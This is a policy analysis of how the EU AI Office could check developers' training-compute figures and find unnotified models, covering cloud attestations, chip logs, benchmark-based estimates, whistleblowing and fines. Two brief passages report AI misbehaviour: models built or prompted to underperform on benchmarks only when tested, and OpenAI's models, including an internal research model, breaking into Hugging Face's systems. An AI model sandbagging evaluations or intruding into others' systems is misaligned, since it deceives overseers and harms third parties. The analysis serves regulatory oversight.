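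### Missing suppliers, shared interests and false statements

A cloud company's truthful attestation can still support a false notification. If the company had supplied only the 2,450 chips listed in the falsified file, it could confirm that file in good faith.

Heim and colleagues expect a compute threshold to make this kind of splitting difficult. They argue that if the threshold is slightly above the compute of today's largest models, a developer building the next generation would need about ten times as much and would have to spread the work over more than ten cloud companies. This argument does not apply at 10^25 FLOP, which many models already exceed. A developer with a run just above that threshold needs only two suppliers, each providing about 2,500 chips.

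A developer that chooses which cloud companies to ask for records could conceal a supplier. The AI Office could make this harder by asking the developer to sign a general waiver addressed to all the large cloud companies. Each company would then state how much computing it had supplied to the developer during the period, even if it was none. The waiver would still not cover smaller cloud companies, resellers or chips that the developer owned. The AI Office or an auditor should add up the amounts, because cloud companies that shared information about their customers with each other could breach competition law.

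Confidentiality clauses are easier to deal with if both companies want to cooperate. Chip numbers and dates can reveal a developer's plans to its competitors, but the developer can waive its own confidentiality rights, and the attestation need not include prices. Under the voluntary approach, the cloud company can still refuse, perhaps because it fears being sued over a mistake, so a missing attestation does not show that the developer is hiding something.

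Ownership is a more serious concern. Heim and colleagues point to the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Amazon and Anthropic. They think such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid AI development. Outright lying would be risky for a large cloud company, since many employees can see the billing records. A true but misleading statement would be safer, such as one confirming that the customer used "at least" 2,450 chips, or one covering only one of the customer's accounts.

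When a developer's cloud company is also a major investor in it, the AI Office should give much more weight to an audited statement than to an unaudited one. For a model trained in the developer's own data centres, only an auditor with access to the site could add independent evidence. Heim and colleagues also suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases.

The consequences for a cloud company that lied are also unclear. The European Commission's implementing regulation describes Article 101 of the AI Act as a power to fine providers of general-purpose models, and does not mention compute providers. A developer that knowingly submitted a false attestation in reply to an Article 91 request could be fined for supplying incorrect information. If the cloud company had deceived the developer too, the Commission might have nobody to fine under the Act. National laws on fraud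 or forgery could apply to the cloud company, but they differ between countries and would usually require proof of intent.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish compute reports through a channel that carries penalties for false reporting, such as their financial disclosures. A penalty clause in the cloud contract would be a weaker substitute. It would protect a developer against its cloud company's mistakes, but a developer that benefited from a false statement would have no reason to sue. An auditor with its own professional liability would be a better safeguard.

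### Logs signed by the hardware

An attestation would depend less on anyone's honesty if the chips produced a record that nobody could alter. Many modern processors, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that lets an outsider confirm facts about a computation without seeing the code or data. Heim and colleagues describe early research on using it to prove how much compute a training run consumed, but say the methods still need testing in commercial data centres.

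In principle, each of the 5,000 chips in the hypothetical run could sign a log of its operations, and the AI Office could add up the logs. But it would also need to know how many chips there were. A developer could hand over 2,450 genuine logs and withhold the other 2,550, just as it could withhold an invoice. The AI Office would therefore still need the cloud company's list of chips, even if the logs were impossible to forge.

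The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which equipment attached to the network records evidence of the work and sends the verifier a signed hash, a short code calculated from the record. The operator keeps the record. If anyone changes it later, it no longer matches the hash. The verifier can afterwards select random parts of the record and have the operator enter them into a secure computer, which releases only the information both sides have agreed to disclose.

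Such a system would be particularly useful against a developer that decides to lie only after training, when it realises that the run has crossed the threshold, because the hashes would already exist by then. A developer that planned the deception from the start could try to feed the system false data, so the verifier would need to be able to trust the recording equipment.

Readings from the chips have a similar weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls the software can invent the readings or replay old ones from permitted work. A developer could do this alone on bare-metal machines or in its own data centre, but would probably need the cloud company's help on an ordinary cloud rental.

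None of this is ready for routine use. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for a complete system of on-chip logs and inspections was not yet available. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), rules on AI in data centres could be verified within a few years if governments or companies made a serious effort to build and install the equipment. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a December 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still found that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. The AI Office will have to rely on ordinary billing and monitoring records to check the notifications it receives now.

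### Energy reports from data centres

The EU already collects some data from data centre operators for environmental reasons. According to Heim and colleagues (2024), operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity had to report their energy performance for 2023 by 15 May 2024, including installed power, energy consumption and data traffic.

The invented run draws 7 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so any EU site that hosted it would be far above that limit. A site with 500 kilowatts could power only a few hundred such chips, which would need roughly two years to do the same work.

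However, an annual total is too coarse to reveal the run. The run uses 10,080 megawatt-hours, about 2% of the 438,000 used by a site that draws 50 megawatts all year. The total also could not show whether the chips were training a model. The meter in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues must take readings at least twice a second because averaging over longer periods hides the rhythm of training.

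The reports can still rule out some false explanations. If a developer claimed to have trained its model at a site that reported 6,000 megawatt-hours for the year, the invented run could not have taken place there within that year. An auditor could also use the reports to help check whether a cloud company's total chip-hours were plausible for one of its sites. The reports don't help with a run outside the EU, where the auditor would need the operator to agree to provide its own meter readings.

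## Finding models that were never notified

If a developer never notifies the AI Office of a model, the Office may have neither figures for a concordance check nor a customer to name in a cloud attestation. Suppose the developer of the invented run releases its 110-billion-parameter model in the EU, sends no notification and publishes nothing about the training. The AI Office can test the model and use what others know about the company's computers, but it has no figure from the developer to check.

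The hard part for the AI Office is knowing which models to ask about. It needs little evidence to make a first request for information, since a request does not require a suspected breach. A letter asking for one model's training compute and how the developer calculated it would be easy to justify, and any answer would give the Office a figure to check.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers in reserve. Such informal contact is less useful for finding unnotified models, because the AI Office may have no dialogue with a developer that has never notified it of anything.

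### Public estimates

The easiest option is to use an existing search. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, looked for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP among recent releases from leading developers, the top scorers on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, an online repository. It exhaustively reviewed the releases of seven companies with enough hardware for large training runs, and reviewed those of other developers more briefly. To find lesser-known developers, it searched leaderboards, including two that focus on China, for models that scored at least as well as the weaker of the models known to be near or above the threshold.

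Epoch AI then estimated the compute of each candidate. When a developer had published enough details, Epoch AI used the same two formulas as the Commission. When some details were missing, it filled the gaps with assumptions. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of assuming that Google trained a model on the generation of its own chips that was current that year. When this was impossible too, Epoch AI estimated compute from the model's performance.

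| Epoch AI's confidence | Models | Example | Basis for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Parameters and training data |
| Low precision | 14 | Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Training cost and a cloud company's prices |
| Speculative | 10 | GPT-4.1, no figure | Performance and the hardware OpenAI had |
| Probably below the threshold, but not ruled out | 22 | Kling, a video generator, no figure | Strong performance, limited hardware |

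The first three rows add up to 33 models at or above the threshold. Six of them have estimates between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, so an error within the 30% margin the Commission allows developers could mean they are actually below it. For one of the six, Inflection-2.5, the calculation came to 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

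The count of 33 is out of date as well as uncertain. The newest models on the list are from mid-2025, although Epoch AI updated its wider database of more than 3,700 models in November 2026. The list's age also limits its legal use, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for any listed model that was on the EU market before August 2025. Other listed models, such as one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, may never have reached the EU market. The list is mainly useful to the AI Office as a guide to which developers are likely to have trained newer models above the threshold.

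What the AI Office can reasonably request depends on where a public estimate's inputs came from. If the developer published parameter and token counts that imply more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the AI Office can include the calculation in its letter and ask why it received no notification. It could reasonably request training logs at the same time. If the estimate relies on an outsider's guess at the number of chips, the AI Office can more easily defend first asking for the developer's own estimate and method. It can ask for invoices later if the answer is unconvincing.

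### The public list and the projections

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no official list appears to be public, so only the AI Office can compare the models Epoch AI names with providers' notifications.

A published list would let researchers, competitors and the developer's own staff notice that a model was missing. But its absence would not prove that the developer had missed a required notification. The Commission might leave out a model in training because the entry would reveal the developer's plans, and a model from before August 2025 might not be due for notification yet.

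The AI Office can't make up for missing names by checking whether it has received roughly as many notifications as it should expect, because the projections are too wide. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and across those dates their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Epoch AI's count of 33 is near the bottom of that range, but it includes only models that outsiders could find.

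Other projections are narrower but look further ahead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that between 103 and 306 released models will be above the threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Epoch AI has projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Only two of the 33 models on its earlier list have compute estimates that high, which suggests the number above 10^25 has grown considerably since. Epoch AI also warns that such counts miss more models as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because developers document smaller models less well and fewer of them meet Epoch AI's criteria.

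If the AI Office had received 60 notifications, it could not tell from these figures whether it was missing five or several hundred. The figures are more useful for planning staffing than for finding a particular developer.

### From test scores back to compute

If a model has no published training details, like the one in the invented run, its performance may be the best public evidence of how much compute was used to train it. Scaling laws describe how a language model's error in predicting text falls as its parameters, data and compute grow, and that error helps predict its benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest using this relationship in reverse to estimate compute from the scores.

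Epoch AI does this by fitting an S-shaped curve for each benchmark to models whose compute is known. A simple curve of this kind has the form:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here s is the share of questions the model answers correctly, x is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the value of x at which the model gets half the questions right. Solving for x gives:

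x = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

On an invented benchmark with m = 24.5 and k = 2, a score of 73% gives x ≈ 25.0, or about 10^25 FLOP, and a score of 75% gives about 1.1 × 10^25. A two-point rise near the top of the scale, from 95% to 97%, has a much larger effect, increasing the estimate from 9.4 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26. Scores on a benchmark that models have almost mastered therefore provide little information about their compute. Epoch AI reduces the effect of any single test by taking the median estimate across all available benchmarks.

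It also tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each model or family out of the data before estimating it.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
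| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Both estimates that put a model on the wrong side of the threshold would have cast suspicion on a developer that had no duty to notify.

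Distillation makes such false alarms more likely, because a distilled model can score far better than the compute that legally counts towards it would suggest. The reliability of an estimate based on benchmark scores therefore depends on whether a larger model was used in training, which few developers disclose. Epoch AI's entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimates 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores and cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that no larger or more expensive model was involved in the training.

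Better data and training methods have a similar effect. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as recent examples of models that achieve more with less compute. The test above overestimated DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the same error would give an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 and put an honest developer above the threshold. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, but newer models may be more efficient still. For that reason, it gave no score-based estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

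Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are even harder to assess. Some of their ability comes from computation done while answering, and some from reinforcement learning, which the older models behind the curves used much less. The estimates could therefore be too high or too low, and Epoch AI does not apply the method to these models. It includes o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they probably build on large earlier models and their developers had the hardware. Based on their size, it thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o4-mini, are probably below the threshold.

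This problem is likely to grow. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for running AI agents had increased 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had increased 2.6-fold. If running a model becomes cheaper, developers can more easily improve its scores by running it for longer.

A developer could also hide a model's ability. Erben and colleagues note that models can be designed or prompted to underperform on benchmarks. This would be an unattractive way to avoid a notification unless the model underperformed only when tested, because customers would otherwise be using the weaker model too.

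Given these error rates, a score-based estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP or more would be a good reason to write to the developer, since the model would still reach the 10^25 threshold if the estimate were five times too high. Among the models whose compute Epoch AI derived from scores, GPT-4.5 is above this level, at 6.4 × 10^25. An estimate between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 would justify a short question, especially if the developer is known to have enough chips to reach the threshold. In either case, the regulator should ask whether the developer distilled the model from a larger one, because distillation is the most likely innocent explanation for a surprisingly good score.

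### Maps of large computing clusters

To find out who has enough chips, the AI Office could keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners, as Erben and colleagues suggest. Much of the information would come from company announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Building and grid-connection permits, where they are public, can show how much power a site may draw, and satellite images can show when a site appears and how it grows. Erben and colleagues also mention energy tracking and disclosures by chip sellers, although the Act does not require chip sellers to disclose anything.

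These methods work best for the largest sites. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, and its power supply and cooling equipment are hard to hide. The invented run needs only 7 megawatts, so it could use part of an ordinary data centre. A satellite image of the building would not show whether it contained AI chips or web servers.

Executive Order 14110, which the US government revoked in January 2025, had the same limitation. It required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough to reach the EU threshold in less than three days at 40% utilisation. The 5,000 chips in the invented run have about 5% of that capacity, so their owner would not have had to report them. A map for the AI Office would have to include much smaller clusters, and there are many more of those.

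A company's cluster shows what the company could have trained. At 40% utilisation, 350,000 H100s could complete about 70 runs the size of the invented one every 60 days, but a company with that many chips also uses them for experiments and for serving its users. The map cannot link any of this work to a particular model. It can also point to the wrong company, because the owner may rent its chips to someone else. The developer of the invented run owns no chips, so the map would show only its cloud company. A rule requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers would reveal such developers, but the Act contains no such rule.

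A map is more useful for ruling companies out. Five hundred H100s running at 60% utilisation for a year would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations with 16-bit numbers, just below the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite the view that a training run is unlikely ever to last more than a year. The AI Office could therefore rule out a developer that had access to fewer chips than that, rented no more and did not train with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to exclude image generators such as Recraft V3, which rank highly but whose developers lack the resources for such a large run.

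The AI Office would struggle to justify a request based only on who owns the chips, because Article 91 concerns a particular model and its provider. It would need to connect the chips to a model on the EU market. A company announcement that a new model had been trained on a named cluster for two months would be enough, since the AI Office could calculate a range for the compute used. A large cluster that started work a few months before its owner released a much stronger model would also be enough. Erben and colleagues would reserve more intrusive monitoring, such as satellite surveillance, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

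### Employees and other insiders

An employee with access to the training plan could answer a question that can't be settled by any of the estimates. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a channel for such people, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models. They can remain anonymous, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by a whistleblower support group that had given limited input on the channel's policies, says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports. The AI Office has committed to confirming receipt within seven days and normally reporting back within three months.

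The European Commission opened two other channels to the public in mid-2026, but neither is suited to reporting a missing notification. The *AI Act Complaint Tool* is for complaints about AI systems, not models. The *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build products on someone else's model. It covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52.

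A downstream company could get around this by complaining that the developer had failed to assess systemic risks, which Article 55 requires for any model in the class. But the company would have to give its name, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the developer could gain access to the file. Few companies would accuse a supplier they depend on, and few would know how much compute that supplier had used.

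### Are cloud employees protected?

Staff at a cloud company may know that a customer used 5,000 chips for two months. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) has prohibited retaliation against people who report breaches of the AI Act. Before then, their main safeguard was confidentiality, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

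The directive protects many cloud employees, but perhaps not all. It applies to people who learn of a breach through their work, and expressly includes those who work for suppliers. The breach can be at their own employer or at a different organisation that they have had contact with in their job. An engineer in Dublin who helped the developer set up its cluster would meet that description. A billing employee who had seen the invoices but never dealt with the developer would have a weaker case, although handling its account might count as contact. People who report directly to an EU body such as the AI Office receive the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

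The employee must also have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach. Reasonable suspicion is enough, but a cloud employee might see only which chips a customer used and when. They might not know whether the customer trained one model or several, and without a public list they could not check whether the customer had notified the AI Office. Publishing the list would help insiders know when they had something to report.

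Protection also depends on location. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that it covers people based in the EU and people elsewhere whose employment contracts come under EU law. An engineer at a data centre in Texas with an American contract can use the AI Office's channel but has no EU protection against dismissal. AIWI notes that American staff may qualify for protection under a US financial regulator's programme if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. Koivula and Koch also warn that some member states have not fully implemented the directive.

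A single credible document could justify a detailed request. An internal estimate of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, dated before training began, would show that the developer expected the model to cross the threshold and when it knew. An anonymous message without documents would support a narrower question, particularly if its details matched a public estimate or a known cluster. The AI Office would have to word either request carefully. If only five people had seen the estimate and the AI Office asked for it by name, the developer could soon work out who had reported it. A request for all compute estimates from a six-month period would be safer.

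### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an investigation. It can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the alert must identify the provider and set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

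*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began. The Commission appointed the scientific panel only on 1 June 2026, two months before that year ended. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, whose expertise includes compute measurement. A special meeting in October 2026 covered loss of control over AI, model monitoring and self-improving AI.

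The panel has no investigators of its own and its members must be independent of model providers, so an alert about an undeclared model would probably rely on the kinds of public evidence described above. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the support of a simple majority, or 31 members of a full panel. The panel can instead ask the Commission to send a request for information. This requires a rapporteur appointed from among the members and the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

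For a suspected missing notification, the second route is the better place to start. Twenty experts can ask for a model's compute figure if they agree that it is uncertain, while an alert requires 31 to agree that there is reason to suspect the model meets the conditions. The Commission can write to a developer without either, but if the developer objected that a request was unnecessary, a reasoned alert from independent experts would be good evidence that it was needed.

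### Models used only inside a company

A model that a developer never releases has no public scores, no downloads and no customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" played the largest confirmed part. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

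Andrš argues that companies cannot assume their internal models fall outside the Act. Whether they have to notify a model depends mainly on the guidelines' test for internal use, which is whether the model is essential to a service for others. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, this test seems to lead to the following results.

| Internal use | Must the developer notify? |
|---|---|
| Research or testing, with no plan to release the model in the EU | No |
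| Testing before a planned EU release | Yes, once the developer knows the model will cross the threshold |
| Checking every answer that a chatbot gives to EU customers | Probably, because the service depends on it |
| Writing code and running experiments for the developer's engineers | Unclear |
| Teaching a smaller model that the developer releases | Unclear |

The last case could leave a large gap. A developer might train a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house and release a distilled model that used 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the parent counts only as a research model, the developer does not have to notify the AI Office of either model. The AI Office could argue that the parent is essential to the service because the released model could not exist without it. The developer would reply that the service runs with the parent switched off, and the guidelines' wording does not settle the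 dispute.

Public estimates and benchmark scores are almost useless for finding such models, and a cluster map shows only that the company had the capacity to train them. The models can therefore be found only through insiders or by accident. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive protects someone who reports risks that arise solely from internal use. An employee would have a stronger claim to protection when reporting that a model supported a service for EU customers and that the developer had failed to notify it, because that failure would breach the Act.

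A request about an internal model should start from the same connection. An incident report, technical paper or employee's statement indicating that the model filters, supervises or helps to produce a service in the EU would be enough for the AI Office to ask what the company uses the model for and how much compute it took to train. Evidence only that the model exists would be a weaker basis, since the developer could answer that it is not the provider of any such model under the Act. The AI Office could still ask about the internal model during an inquiry into a released one, for example to find out whether the internal model had generated private training data for the released model.

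## Deciding a case on incomplete evidence

Even after several requests for information, the AI Office may not know whether a model passed 10^25 FLOP. The developer's estimates may conflict, a cloud company may have declined to give a statement, or the only figure may come from an outside researcher. The Office must still decide what to do, and its options require very different amounts of proof. It can classify a model as systemic-risk without a reliable compute figure, but it would struggle to fine a developer for failing to notify without one.

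### The options

| Option | When it fits | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the figure | An error would not change the model's class, or nothing contradicts the file | Whether a consistent file is true |
| Ask again | A specific missing document could settle the question | Whether the developer has handed over everything |
| Evaluate the model | The developer's answers were insufficient | Often the compute, unless code or checkpoints reveal it |
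| Designate the model | Its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold | Whether the developer should have notified it |
| Open proceedings for a fine | There is evidence of a breach or a false answer, and of intent or negligence | Possibly whether the model belongs in the class |

The AI Office can use these options in any order, except that it must request information before evaluating a model outside the systemic-risk class. It could designate a model and seek a fine at the same time.

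Article 93 also gives the Commission powers over the model itself. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can order a developer to meet its obligations, reduce risks, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A structured dialogue normally comes first, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers in it binding. The open letter described by Uuk calls for the Commission to use the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. A recall would be far out of proportion to a dispute about whether a run used 9.9 × 10^24 or 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

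### Designation without a compute figure

The AI Office can avoid the dispute about compute by using Article 51(1)(b), which lets the Commission decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Article 52 expressly allows such a decision, called designation, even when nobody has notified the Commission of the model. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

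Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk. Under Recital 111, the decision should rest on an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so a model need not stand out on every one. The AI Office could find some of the evidence without the developer's help.

| Criterion | Evidence available without the developer |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | A count from the files, if the model is open-weight |
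| Quality or size of the training data | Usually little |
| Training compute | Public estimates, including of cost, time or energy |
| Types of input and output, such as text or images | The product itself |
| Capabilities, autonomy and access to tools | Benchmarks and the AI Office's own tests |
| Business users in the EU | Usually little, but easy to request |
| Registered end users | Company announcements |

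Compute remains one of the criteria, but the annex allows weaker evidence of it. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of training can together indicate the amount of compute. For the invented run of 5,000 chips, these would be about €14.4 million, 60 days and 10,080 megawatt-hours. These figures suggest a run close to the threshold, which may be enough for a designation even though they don't show whether the run exceeded it.

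A model's reach can count toward classifying it as a systemic risk even if its training compute is unknown. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption covers only one criterion and is not enough by itself to classify the model, but a developer would find it hard to dispute its own customer numbers. For the models behind AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, although it calls this thinking preliminary.

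Designation can also cover models that the compute rules miss. A distilled model may be as capable as a much larger one while its legal compute total stays below 10^25 FLOP, because the parent model's training doesn't count. If the AI Office can show that the distilled model is as capable as others in the systemic-risk class, it doesn't need to determine how much of the parent's compute to attribute to the distilled model.

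Good evidence of a model's capability is hard to get. If a model hasn't been classified as posing systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate it only when the developer's answers were insufficient. Otherwise, the Office has to use public results or test the model as an ordinary customer would. This is fairly easy for a strong model sold to the public, but not for one that runs only inside a company.

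### What designation does not prove

Designation brings a model under the same systemic-risk duties as a notification would have, so a dispute about past chip-hours need not delay them.

Designating a model under Article 51(1)(b) does not prove that its developer broke the law by failing to notify. The duty to notify applies to models that have high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a), whereas the Commission designates a model under Article 51(1)(b) because it finds the model equivalent to those. The designation also doesn't establish when the developer knew that its model would cross the threshold. And because the Commission's decision is what classifies the model as a systemic risk, the developer could argue that it had no systemic-risk duties before that date. A company that avoided notification for a year might therefore lose nothing when its model is designated, unless the AI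 Office could also prove the earlier breach.

The AI Office could prove a failure to notify without evidence of how much compute the developer used. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, so a model below it could still have them, and its developer would then have to notify. The AI Office would have to show that the model matched or exceeded the most advanced models at the time. Even then, the developer could reply that it had followed the European Commission's guidelines by monitoring its compute, and it would be hard to call such a developer negligent.

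### The developer's right to disagree

Under Article 52(2), a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but the argument must rest on the model's specific characteristics. A developer that declares 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, is instead denying that the presumption applies, so it has nothing to rebut.

The best candidates for removal from the systemic-risk class are models that used a lot of compute but gained little capability from it. The developer of a model trained with 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP could submit benchmark results showing that the model was well behind the leading ones, and the small excess over the threshold would support its case. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

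A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment under Article 52(5), but only after six months and only for "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A company that stayed silent before the designation therefore can't use this procedure to present benchmark results it already had. If the Commission maintains the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The general right to be heard in EU law should give a developer a chance to comment before the decision, although Article 52 sets out no procedure for this. The developer could also challenge the designation in court.

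These rules give a developer close to the threshold a reason to notify and argue its case immediately. They also help the AI Office, because the developer has to put on record a compute estimate and evidence of the model's capabilities.

### When the Commission can impose a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out four grounds for fining a model provider:

- it infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
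- it did not comply with a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- it did not comply with a measure under Article 93
- it did not give access to a model for an evaluation.

In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. For a developer with €40 million, the maximum is €15 million, slightly more than the invented run cost. The actual fine must be proportionate and reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so a late notification of a model just over the threshold should draw a much smaller fine.

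Under the first ground, the AI Office must prove that a provider that did not notify had a duty to do so. The presumption in Article 51(2) does not help, because it depends on the disputed compute figure. In EU competition cases, the courts give companies the benefit of the doubt, and they would probably do the same here. If so, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two would be too weak if its range included the threshold.

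The second ground for a fine requires less evidence. If a developer tells the AI Office that it trained a model on 2,450 chips, and the Office can prove that the developer used 5,000, the answer was false whether the run used 9 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Records that can't establish how much compute the run used can therefore still support a fine. Refusing to answer is also enough for a fine on its own, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

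The wording of the AI Office's requests is important. If asked whether a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the developer can give an answer that it can defend as a reasonable estimate. The AI Office can instead ask how many chips the developer used, on which dates and from which suppliers, and later show whether the answer was true or false.

Intent and negligence depend on what the developer knew. If its internal forecast was above the threshold and it didn't notify, that would be strong evidence of intent. A company that rented 5,000 chips for two months and never estimated its compute was probably negligent. A company that documented a careful estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP may have been neither negligent nor intentionally in breach, even if the true figure was higher.

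### The procedure and its time limits

The European Commission's implementing regulation, 2026/1755, governs proceedings for a fine. After opening proceedings, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time. Its reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence, and must be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

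In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It must find a prima facie infringement, meaning one that the evidence supports at first sight, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A missing notification might count as the infringement but would rarely show such a risk. The Commission would have a much better case if tests indicated that an undeclared model could carry out serious cyberattacks.

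The Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period starts on the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, on the day it stops. A false answer happens on one day, but a failure to notify arguably continues until the developer notifies. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. An insider could therefore come forward several years after training and still prompt a fine, although by then the cloud company may have deleted its records.

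The Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

### File access and the reluctant cloud company

After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the evidence against it. It receives redacted copies of every document that the findings mention. A limited number of outside lawyers and experts, whom the developer names in advance, can normally see the whole file.

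This access is fair to the developer, which can't answer a claim about 5,000 chips without knowing where the number came from. But it gives a cloud company a reason not to volunteer records, because volunteering them counts as agreeing to the access. If an invoice comes from the developer instead, the regulation does not treat the cloud company as having agreed.

Redaction protects prices and technical details better than the relationship with the customer. A developer that rented 7.2 million chip-hours from one cloud provider would recognise that provider's records even with the name removed. It might then give its next contract to a competitor, and the provider would have received nothing for taking that risk.

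The regulation does limit the harm disclosure can cause. The outside experts cannot be employees of the developer, may not pass on what they read, and must tell the Commission if they join the developer or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation. Anyone who obtains documents through file access can use them only in the same case or in related proceedings about the AI Act, so the developer could not use them in an ordinary lawsuit over a breach of confidentiality. The Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence, but only in exceptional circumstances, so a cloud company can't count on this when it decides whether to help.

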